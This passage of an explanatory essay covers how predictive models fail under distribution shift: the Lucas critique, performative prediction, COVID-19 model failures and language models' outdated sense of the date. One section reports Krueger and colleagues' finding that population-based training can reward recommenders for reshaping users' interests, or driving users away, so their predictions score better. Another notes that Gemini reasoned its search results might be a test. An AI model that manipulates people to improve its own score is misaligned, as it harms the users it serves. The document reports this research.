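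The remedy may itself be open to Lucas's critique, according to a proof by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. Rudebusch describes a related objection. People who look ahead will already have considered that government policy might change, so an analyst shouldn't treat the change as a complete surprise that everyone then believes is permanent.

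The assumption that technology stays fixed is especially doubtful when AI is causing the change. Lucas noted that new technology can alter the relations in a model even when expectations play no part. A model based on what firms could produce with human workers in 2020 might predict the effects of a new tax well but fail once AI did much of the work.

### When a naive forecast wins

A model can also fail when a long-standing average shifts, whatever the reason. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry showed that a naive forecast can beat a model with a sound economic basis after such a structural break.

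As an invented example, suppose unemployment has averaged 5% for decades, and whenever it differs from that average, half the gap closes by the next quarter. A model that has learned this correctly will forecast 5 + 0.5(y − 5), where y is the current rate. If the long-run average then rises to 9%, the model will still pull every forecast towards 5%. The naive forecast is that next quarter's rate will be the same as this quarter's.

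| Quarter after the break | Actual rate | Model's forecast | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 6.5% | 8% |
| 4 | 8.75% | 6.75% | 8.5% |

Neither method predicts the break. Afterward, the model's forecast is two points too low every quarter until someone corrects it, while the naive forecast's error halves each quarter. When there is no break, the naive method is less accurate because it treats random movements as lasting. If random shocks were added to this example without a break, its average squared error would be a third larger than the model's.

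Forecasters often combine the two methods. Lucas described them checking a model's recent errors and, if it had been predicting too high, lowering its constant term by the average error. These adjustments made the forecasts issued with the Wharton model, a large US model of the time, better than those from its published equations. Economic forecasters faced a much larger break when COVID-19 arrived in 2020.

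Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is a well-known example from outside economics. It estimated current flu levels from people's searches, avoiding the delay in official figures based on visits to doctors. It missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. In early 2013, its estimates of flu-related doctor visits were about twice the official figure. Political scientist David Lazer and colleagues argued in 2014 that Google's changes to its own search service, such as suggesting related health searches, had probably contributed to the overestimate. If so, Google had partly caused the change in searches that made its model wrong. Psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues later found that a rule using only the most recent official figure made smaller errors than Google's model.

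In the constructed tax case above, "the same as last year" would have given the finance ministry the correct revenue of 240, but that rule doesn't help the ministry decide what to do next. Suppose the ministry considers raising the tax on capital income from 15% to 20%. If the 600 of capital income stays in the country, total revenue rises to 150 + 120 = 270. If owners respond by moving a quarter of it abroad, revenue is 150 + 90 = 240 and the ministry gains nothing. Last year's figure doesn't show which will happen, so the ministry needs some understanding of what the owners want and can do. Fresh data help a lot with breaks that have already happened, but much less with the effects of a new action.

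### Predictions that change what they predict

Computer scientists have a more general theory of this feedback. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their main idea is a map from models to data. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D is the same for every θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss (its penalty for error) on a case Z, the performative risk is

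PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases drawn from D(θ)

An optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A stable model produces data on which no other model has a lower loss, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The two can differ because a different model would have produced different data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same calculation works for a bank. Suppose that 70% of a high-risk group would default if the bank charged everyone the same rate. After the bank starts to act on its predictions, the group's default rate becomes

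70% + 0.2 × (predicted rate − 50%)

A low-risk group mirrors this, starting from 30%. If the bank predicts 75% for the high-risk group, exactly 75% default, so the model is stable. But the optimal model predicts about 83%, and about 77% then default. Its prediction is wrong by more than six points, yet its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.1875). This is because the exaggerated prediction causes more of these customers to default, which moves the group's default rate further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict.

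### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Developers usually respond to shift by retraining on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model. If the model changes by one unit, the distribution of data moves by at most ε units, measured by the earth mover's distance. This distance treats each distribution as a pile of earth and measures how much earth has to be moved, and how far, to turn one pile into the other. γ measures how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best value, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the model gets closer to the stable one if εβ/γ is below 1.

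Suppose a website estimates the price of a standard flat, in units of $10,000, and sellers look at the estimate before setting their price. Flats would cost 10 without the website, and sellers add ε times the estimate. The website retrains by setting its next estimate, θ′, to the price that flats actually sold for:

θ′ = 10 + εθ

If the loss is half the squared error, β and γ are both 1, so retraining should converge when ε is below 1. With ε = 0.5 and a first estimate of 10, the next estimates are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they eventually settle at 20. With ε = 1.2, they are 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep rising by larger and larger amounts. The formula would stop holding once buyers ran out of money, but the rising prices could do a lot of damage before then.

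The result can still be bad when the estimates settle. At 20, the website's estimates are perfectly accurate and retraining doesn't change them, but flats cost twice what they would have cost without the website. An audit comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal this problem.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model is close to every optimal one if people react weakly enough and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that with stronger reactions, a stable model can be the worst one possible. In its example, ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so retraining converges, but to the model with the highest performative risk.

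Some problems have no stable model, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also points out. The navigation app that fills a fast side street with traffic could be one of them. After retraining, it predicts congestion there, so everyone stays away, and the next retraining sends them all back. Even with nightly retraining, this cycle could continue for years, with the app's predictions wrong each day.

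The theorem is a poor guide to large AI systems. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) emphasises that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. One assumption is that the loss has a single lowest point and rises steadily on all sides of it, which is not true of the neural networks in language models. Retraining them might still converge, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Another assumption is that the map D stays the same over time, so that using the same model twice produces the same data. That is doubtful for an adviser whose users learn from experience, and more so in a world that other AI systems are changing.

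### When a system gains by changing people

In all these examples, the developer might cause a shift without wanting to, but a system can also be rewarded for causing one. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can improve its score by understanding users better, by changing their interests until they are easier to predict, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

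They built a very simple test of whether a training method takes the second route. At each step, the system predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its best honest predictions are 0 and 0, which give an average total squared error of 2 per step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes completely predictable at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the first number at every step therefore lowers the average error to about 1.25 from the second step on.

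Ordinary training passed this test because it adjusted each prediction to reduce the current error and ignored later effects. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many systems side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Systems that happened to make their future easier scored better and were copied, which could lead to high rates of failure even though the scoring method stayed the same. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way also changed users' interests earlier, faster and more. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that recommendations affected interests. It therefore shows that this training method can have these effects, but not how often they occur in real services.

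They also tried moving the systems between separate copies of the environment, so that none stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

The distinction matters because only an unintended shift is clearly a competence failure. An honest property adviser that learned its estimates were doubling prices would try to change how it gave them, whereas a system selected for making prices predictable could use the same information to make them more predictable. But causing a shift isn't always bad. Krueger and colleagues mention a collision-warning system, which works when drivers brake and thereby make its predictions false.

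### Language models as economic advisers

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to language models. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a simulated society in which language models play workers with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US Census statistics, while a planner sets tax rates. The workers periodically vote to choose the planner. According to the paper, these votes stabilise the results and mitigate the Lucas critique, because the rules can change along with the economy.

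That seems too optimistic. Simulated workers can respond to a new tax, which is better than assuming they won't. But they respond as a language model predicts people would, and the model learned how people respond from text written under old policies. If real people reacted differently to an unprecedented tax, a vote among simulated people wouldn't reveal it.

In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) address the concern that a language model can give economic advice that sounds reasonable but doesn't fit how an economy works. They put a model in charge of policy in six simulated economies where households and firms plan ahead. At each turn, the model is given the state of the economy, chooses an action within set limits, and receives a reward based on the results, which may come several quarters after the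 decision that caused them. This is a better test than asking whether advice is plausible, because the model's reward depends on what its decisions do. But the simulators rely on the same kind of deep parameters that Estrella and Fuhrer found could be unstable, so a model could do well in all six and fail in an economy that AI had transformed.

The comparison with economic policy is closest for an AI whose advice many people follow. In the property example, suppose each seller who uses the website adds 1.5 times the estimate to the price, while other sellers ignore the estimate. On average, ε is then 1.5 times the share of sellers who use the website. At a share of 10%, ε is 0.15 and estimates settle at about 11.8. At 80%, ε is 1.2 and estimates grow without limit. A small trial could therefore go well and still be almost no guide to what would happen after a full launch. If rival websites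 used models that made similar estimates, their users would count towards the share too.

Some advice doesn't have this problem. How explosive a compound is doesn't depend on what people expect, so an AI calling it safe doesn't make it more explosive. The chemistry laboratory's reviewer failed because the compounds were new, and better chemistry could have fixed that. Lucas's argument therefore applies less to an AI that advises mainly on physical questions than to one that advises on taxes, hiring or elections, although the first AI's advice may still change which compounds people make.

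A language model also differs from a 1970s economic model because its training data probably included discussions of the Lucas critique. If the government in the invented economy asked it about 6% inflation, it could answer that people's expectations would catch up. This is a reason to expect a capable AI to avoid the textbook versions of this mistake. But it is harder to predict how much people will respond than to predict that they will. In the tax example, the adviser would need to predict whether owners would move a quarter of their capital income abroad or none of it, and there might be no past case to learn from.

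Lucas thought people's responses were most predictable when a government followed a stable rule that everybody understood. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence." An AI adviser could similarly publish a rule for how its recommendations depend on the data and follow it, but this would be hard for developers who replace their models every few months.

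## What happened to predictive models when COVID-19 arrived

Within a few weeks in March 2020, COVID-19 changed how people in many countries shopped, worked and fell ill. Hospitals, companies and economists were already using predictive models trained on data from earlier years, so the pandemic is the best-recorded case of one sudden change affecting many models at once. These models went wrong because the world no longer matched their training data. Researchers also hurried to build hundreds of new models to diagnose the disease or predict its course, but most of these went wrong because they were trained on data from too few patients or the wrong ones.

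### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing it in the next six hours. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted how many patients reached the alert threshold of 6 each day, before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

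| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come to only 14% of those who remained. The loss of healthier patients therefore can't explain the additional 410 alerts a day.

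The increase in alerts doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate, because sicker patients would also have triggered more alerts, and Wong and colleagues didn't check which patients had sepsis. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) say more definitely that the pandemic fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is plausible because COVID-19 also causes fever and one of them chairs the University of Michigan committee that switched the model off, but they give no figures.

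Nurses at Michigan were the first to raise the problem, reporting more alerts than they could handle, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The pause relieved the nurses but did not give them a better prediction. Even accurate alerts might have been of little use, because many hospitals' procedures for responding to them assume a bacterial infection.

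The model also had an older problem that took much longer to become public. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and often raised false alarms. The article connects these results with the pandemic, but the hospital stays were in 2018 and 2019. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* (2026), a review of AI in healthcare, attributes the poor results to differences between the patients used to develop the model and the patients it was later used on. Researchers didn't publish the results until 2021. The flood of alerts led to action within weeks, but the missed cases went unreported for years, perhaps because a missed case produces no alert that would prompt nurses to complain.

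### Predicting what is on the shelf

Instacart, a US company that sends people to collect groceries from shops for its customers, uses a model to predict whether each item will be in stock. Before the pandemic, the past few weeks were a good enough guide for these predictions. Then customers began to stockpile toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs. Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that a measure of how many items were found in shops fell from 93% to 61% from mid-March, which alerted the engineers. Vanian also describes the measure as the model's accuracy, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from bad predictions and how much from empty shelves.

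The engineers trained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. Instacart's chief technology officer gives slightly different figures in *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, saying the company cut the data from 30 days to a week or even three days. By June the measure was back to about 85%. Instacart could recover this quickly because its shoppers mark every item as found or not found. It therefore learns within hours whether a prediction was right, while a bank that makes five-year loans may wait years.

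Instacart later acknowledged that its models react slowly to abrupt changes because they need a lot of new data, and it added thresholds that staff can change without retraining the models. Suppose the app normally offers items with at least a 60% predicted chance of being in stock, and staff raise this to 85% in a crisis (both figures are invented). The app would then hide some items that were available, but fewer customers would order something that wasn't there. The predictions would be no better, but the company would act on them more cautiously. Instacart has since had smaller crises of the same kind, including floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula.

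### Economic models and the extreme months

US unemployment rose by 10 percentage points in April 2020, to 14.7%. That was about a hundred times its typical monthly change. Many economists forecast with a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several quantities from the recent past of all of them. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, changed the standard model by adding one factor, s_t:

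y_t = C + B₁y_{t−1} + … + B_p y_{t−p} + s_t ε_t

Here y_t is the list of this month's values, C is a constant, the B terms hold the relations the model has learned, and ε_t is the part it could not predict. The factor s_t is the size of the surprises relative to normal times. It equals 1 until February 2020, has a separate value for each of the next three months, and then falls gradually back towards 1. Lenza and Primiceri estimated it at about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May.

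Standard estimation assumes that s_t, the scale of surprises in month t, is always 1. It also minimises squared errors, so a surprise 70 times the usual size counts as much as 4,900 ordinary ones. Lenza and Primiceri had fewer than 400 months of data. When they treated the three extreme months as ordinary, the estimated effects of a rise in unemployment became explosive. Their method divides each month's data by s_t, which reduces April's weight to 1/4,900 of a normal month's.

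Leaving out the three months gave almost the same relations but made forecasts far too confident. Lenza and Primiceri assumed that the extra volatility after May would probably fade by 20% a month. If surprises in May were typically 20 times their normal size, those in November would still be about six times normal (1 + 19 × 0.8⁶), whereas a model estimated without the pandemic data would put them at their normal size. Lenza and Primiceri wrote in 2020 that leaving out the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they say only that it may do so.

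The relations themselves seem to have held up fairly well. Cascaldi-Garcia's *Pandemic Priors* cites work by Schorfheide and Song, who found that forecasts made after the worst months were about as good as those from before the pandemic. They recommended leaving out data from March to June 2020. Cascaldi-Garcia's own test favoured discounting most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic.

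Instacart's engineers discarded old data and relied on the new, while the economists kept the old data and gave the new less weight. Both were probably right. The right response depends on whether the underlying relationship has changed or the data have only become much noisier for a while, and a few weeks of strange numbers may not show which. A system that always retrained on the latest data would have ruined the economic model, and one that always dismissed extreme data would have kept telling customers they could get toilet paper. People could choose correctly because they knew about the virus, the lockdowns and the stockpiling from outside the models' data.

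### Does Zillow belong here?

Zillow, a US property website, bought houses at prices based partly on its own algorithm, then repaired and resold them. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business and lay off about 25% of its staff. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

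The pandemic may have contributed to Zillow's losses, because US house prices rose unusually fast in 2020 and early 2021 before the growth slowed. An algorithm that projected continued fast growth would have set offers too high. But by then Zillow had more than a year of pandemic data, so the first shock does not explain the error. Management decisions also mattered. Press reports at the time said that Zillow had raised its offers to buy more houses, and a shortage of builders delayed repairs and sales.

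A buyer can also lose money in this way when nothing has changed. Suppose, for illustration, that every house is worth $300,000 and the algorithm's offers are equally likely to be 5% too high or 5% too low. If owners know what their houses are worth, they accept only the high offers, and the company overpays by $15,000 on every house it buys, although its offers are right on average. Testing the algorithm on all houses would not reveal this problem. Zillow's losses are therefore weak evidence about how well models work after sudden change, but they are a good example of how people's responses can make it expensive to act on an accurate model.

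### Models built in a hurry

Doctors needed to know who had COVID-19 and who was likely to become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, began reviewing models for this purpose almost as soon as they appeared. By 7 April 2020 they had found 66, and they rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias. A model at high risk of bias probably performs worse than its developers reported, though it may still be of some use.

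In the final version of their review, covering research up to February 2021, Wynants and colleagues counted 731 new models or tests of existing ones. They assessed the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how it would progress. Only 29 had a low risk of bias, while 545 had a high one. The most common fault was too little data, which affected 67%. Half of the models came from studies with no more than 414 patients. The typical number who had the outcome being predicted, such as death, was only 74, and with so few cases a model can easily learn coincidences.

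Some researchers also left out patients who had neither recovered nor died by the end of the study. Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 patients, 100 have died, 300 have gone home and 600 are still in hospital. Leaving out the 600 gives a death rate of 25%. If 60 of them later die and the rest recover, the true rate is 16%. Other researchers had no COVID-19 outcomes to train on because there was not yet enough data, so they used substitutes from earlier years, such as hospital admissions for other kinds of pneumonia.

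Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans had similar problems. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found 2,212 papers, of which 415 seemed relevant and 61 passed their checks for quality and documentation. They concluded that none of the models in those 61 papers was fit for clinical use, even though some had reported accuracies of up to 99%. In 47 of the papers, the researchers had tested their model only on images from the same source as the training data. In another paper, the researchers claimed that their test set was separate, without realising that it contained their training images.

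Several papers compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who did not. A model trained on such data can get a perfect score just by telling adults from children. It would then diagnose COVID-19 in every patient on an adult ward.

The models were unreliable from the start, as reviewers could tell from the papers alone, and most of these faults were not caused by changes in the virus. The faults matter for the argument about retraining because they show that new data can arrive quickly and still be too scarce or too unrepresentative to learn from. Sometimes the models were also no longer needed by the time better data existed. Wynants and colleagues stopped updating their review of diagnostic models because tests for the virus had become widely available after the summer of 2020.

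### What held up

NEWS2, a score that British hospitals already used, was one of the two best predictors of deterioration in a test on 411 COVID-19 patients at one UK centre. It combines breathing rate, oxygen level, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and alertness with whether the patient needs extra oxygen. The other top predictor, Carr's model, was new but added age and laboratory results to NEWS2. REMS, an older emergency score, was among the best predictors of death.

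A likely reason is that breathing rate and oxygen level show how ill someone is, whatever the cause. The sepsis alarm had the narrower task of recognising one kind of illness, which a new disease could resemble. Even the best performance was modest, though. The test results ranged from 0.56 to 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 22 tests of existing models that Wynants and colleagues rated at low risk of bias came from this one study.

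Larger and better-designed new models also did well, sometimes after a small correction. The four QCovid models, which predict hospital admission and death in the UK population, at first underestimated the danger for people at high risk. Researchers fixed this by recalibrating the models, which means adjusting the predicted risks to match the observed ones. Recalibrating a model takes much less data than building a new one. Suppose a model gives three people risks of 4%, 8% and 16%, and vaccination then cuts everyone's risk by three-quarters. The predictions are now four times too high, but they still rank the three people correctly, so dividing them by four fixes the model. Wynants and colleagues expected variants and vaccines to cause mainly this kind of error.

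Training on more varied patients may also help. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), written by the developers of hospital models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury, reports that variety among patients made the models generalise better. But training data from 2019 could not have included COVID-19, however varied the patients were.

### How a change caused by AI would differ

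The pandemic was in some ways a harsh test because it hit many models at once, with little warning, when hospital staff had no time to spare. Even so, Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts within a month, and Instacart recovered most of its lost accuracy in about three months. This supports the view that people can manage a sudden shift when results come back quickly and someone is monitoring them.

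But everyone also knew that something had happened, and roughly when. Lenza and Primiceri say their method is simple because they knew the exact month in which volatility jumped. They doubt that models which infer volatility from past data would have worked, since such models don't allow for changes larger than those already in the data. AI has no equivalent of March 2020, because it might change job applications in one month and the tax base over ten years, with no announcement of when either change began.

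A slower change would give developers more time to retrain, but it would be easier to miss. If Instacart's measure had fallen by half a percentage point a month, it would have taken more than five years to go from 93% to 61%, and an alarm set for a five-point fall in a month would never have gone off. Staff might have blamed each small decline on the season or on a few badly run shops. The nurses at Michigan could compare the alerts with the patients they were treating. A hospital that had handed more of that work to AI might have had fewer people able to do this.

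Switching off a hospital's sepsis model or reweighting three months of economic data also had no effect on how the virus spread. If an AI system's own advice had caused people to change their behaviour, retraining the system could have changed it again. Much of ordinary life returned after 2020, so economists who had set aside the extreme months could go back to relationships learned over thirty years. If AI permanently changes how people work and what they earn, the unusual months will be the first data on the new conditions, and leaving them out would only delay learning from them.

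## Whether language models know how far the world has moved since training

In March 2020, nurses and engineers knew from sources other than their models that something had changed. Unless somebody tells a language model the date, shows it recent news or lets it search the web, it has only its training data, and it may not know when those data end.

### Why a cutoff is not a single date

Training data contain little about the last months before a model's knowledge cutoff, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the text in a newly collected dataset can also be old.

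Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how old a model's knowledge really is. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version from every month between April 2016 and April 2023, and calculated how well each model predicted each version. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of N words is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | the words before wᵢ))

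Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gave every correct next word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Three models trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020 had an effective cutoff of that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia as it was in 2019. Larger models had the same effective cutoffs as smaller ones trained on the same data.

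Cheng and colleagues found two causes. Even new editions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that most developers use, contain many old pages. Near-copies of articles also often survive developers' attempts to delete duplicates. The makers of one model, FalconRW, left out Wikipedia's site, but the model still learned Wikipedia text from sites that had copied it. For example, if nine old copies of a tax guide give a rate of 20% and one updated copy gives 25%, a model trained on all ten sees the old rate nine times as often, even if a crawler collected every page last week.

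Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't help much. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked many models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for dates after which the scores dropped. Grok-4's scores dropped in late 2024, matching its developer's announced cutoff, but when asked, the model gave November 2023. OpenAI gave a mid-2024 cutoff for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, but the model's scores dropped after September 2023, and it gave its cutoff as September 2021.

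Some models are better than others at showing where their knowledge ends. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in those periods. If declining scored zero, its answers averaged about 1.75 in both of the earlier periods, so it seems to have had less knowledge of recent events and declined more questions about them as a result. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, and by the same calculation its answers averaged about 0.28, so most of them must have been wrong.

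### What year a model thinks it is

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues argued in *Mind the Gap* (2021) that researchers were testing language models on text from the same period as the training data, although people would use the models on later text. The growing gap between what a model learned and the current state of the world has since become known as temporal drift. *Set the Clock* (2024) studied the related problem of models that answer as if it were an earlier year, and looked for ways to align them with a chosen date.

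A model could estimate the date without being told. Models usually come out some months after their training cutoff and stay in use for about a year, so if a model's knowledge ends in January 2025, its best guess would be late 2025 or 2026. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that models don't allow for this delay. Their estimates fell within about a year of the end of their training data, regardless of when they were used.

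They measured the estimate in two ways. One was to ask for the current year. The other was to give the model the words "In 2021 there", or the same with another year, and see whether it continued with a past tense such as "was" or with "is" or "will". The year implied by the model's grammar is the first year y for which

p_y(past) < p_y(present or future)

In 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, the estimated date differed from the end of the training data by only ten months on average. The year models give when asked comes from later training on example conversations and is easy to change. Adding 200 to every year in those conversations led a small model to say that the year was 2223.

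### Refusing to believe the news

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and the model insisted that it was still 2024, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of trying to trick it and pointed out supposed signs that the images were fake. He then realised that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. When he turned it on, the model found the news itself, accepted the date and apologised.

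The model had some reason to be suspicious. People do try to deceive language models, AI can produce convincing news pages, and without search the model couldn't check anything. But it wrongly assumed that little time had passed since its training cutoff. If it had expected to be in use a year later, the date on the articles would not have surprised it.

Searching the web doesn't always remove the doubt. In *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a user describes asking Gemini 3 Pro questions in February 2026 with search on and reading its reasoning. The reasoning included the possibilities that real reports about the US government were satire or described an alternate reality, and that the search results were made up to test the model. Its answers were still nearly always reasonable. Rohin Shah had doubted Vanessa Kosoy's simulation scenario partly because early AI systems might not think about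 simulations at all. Gemini's reasoning weakens that objection, though nothing suggests that the model was inclined to do anything drastic as a result.

These are anecdotes about one family of models, and nobody appears to have tested systematically how often models reject true news because it is dated after their cutoff. Research on related questions suggests what might go wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) reports that a model judging videos by their content alone was too sceptical of unusual but genuine events, and in one case treated 29 February 2024 as a date that did not exist. A model that could search instead took a lack of reports as proof that an event had not happened. As an invented example, suppose that half of surprising claims are true and that a search in the first hour finds reports of 40% of the true ones and none of the false ones. Finding no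 reports should then lower the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 37.5%, which is far from disproving it.

Models may also have trouble telling unlikely events from impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to sentences about improbable and impossible events. In the hardest version of the test, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The test measured sentence probabilities, and a model that reasons before it answers might do better.

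Models probably disbelieve some kinds of news more than others. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) distinguishes claims that contradict what a model firmly knows from claims about events after its cutoff, where it "has no prior to overcome". News of a new president or a new year contradicts the training data, while news of an earthquake last week does not. If this is right, models will resist news most where the world has changed most. If AI were transforming the world, much of the important news would be about such changes.

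### An outdated picture of AI

A model's knowledge of AI goes out of date faster than its knowledge of most subjects. When the same user asked Gemini 3 Pro which language models were at the frontier, its reasoning treated GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative future models, although both were on sale.

Part of the problem is unavoidable, because no text written before a model exists can describe how well it performs. Every model therefore learns about AI from descriptions of its predecessors, and even a model trained on very recent data would be out of date about its own abilities.

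The error could be large. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR's measurements suggested, a model whose knowledge of AI is fourteen months out of date will underestimate that length about elevenfold (2^3.5 ≈ 11.3). Progress on real work seems to have been slower than on METR's tasks, so the true factor is probably smaller. A model might also overestimate what AI can do, since its training data include exaggerated claims about AI as well as old test results.

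Suppose a government asks such a model where to set a threshold for special oversight of AI agents. The model recommends covering any agent that can work alone for eight hours, because it expects only a few experimental systems to qualify in the next two years. That advice would have been sensible when the model's training data were collected, but suppose ordinary office products already qualify. The regulator is then responsible for thousands of products but has enough staff to oversee only a dozen.

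A model that plans work for other AIs could make the same mistake. If it plans as if they can manage only an hour's work, it will split an eleven-hour job into eleven pieces and check each one, which wastes time but does little harm. The same underestimate might also lead it to give them broad access to a company's computers, because the agents described in its training data couldn't have done much damage with that access.

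### Telling the model the date

The easiest remedy is for developers to state the date in the instructions they place before every conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on a small model, using 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. After training with such instructions, the model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a version without that training.

But the year implied by its grammar matched the target in only 1.7% of cases. It stayed between 2019 and 2030, whatever year the instructions gave. Most of the targets were years that no user would need. When the instructions said 2029, the grammar moved to 2029, so the failure may be milder for a gap of a year or two. The problem persisted in larger models. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the year it had been given, but its grammar matched that year only 53% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B's matched 1% of the time.

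It isn't clear how much this matters for advice, since a model could get its verb tenses wrong and still reason well. But the result shows that a model can give the correct date without using it everywhere it is relevant. In one of the user's examples, Gemini 3 Pro took the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as more evidence that it was in a test.

### Searching the web

Search can supply what the training data lack, but only if the model detects that it needs to search. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about common knowledge and 200 about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions, and when it searched,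 it was right 38 times out of 39. On more than half of the news questions where it did not search, it answered that it lacked the information.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Mistral Small and Grok 4 Fast were told to search only for current information or obscure facts, and GPT-5 mini wasn't. More worryingly, all three models relied on the wording of the question. GPT-5 mini searched 98% of the time when the question contained a year or a word such as "recent", and 82% of the time when it didn't. The figures were 99% and 77% for Grok 4 Fast, and 34% and 2% for Mistral Small.

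Many questions depend on recent changes but don't contain a word like "latest", so a model that searches only when it sees such a word would answer them without searching. For example, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, without search, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers required action. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, but the model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and gave no sign that they might be out of date.

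Developers have not settled on how often a model should search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared several products on the same 1,000 requests and found that GPT searched the web on 14% of them and Claude on 83%. Models have been searching more often, so failures to look things up may become less common.

Finding the right page isn't enough either. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 144 questions about facts that change over days or weeks:

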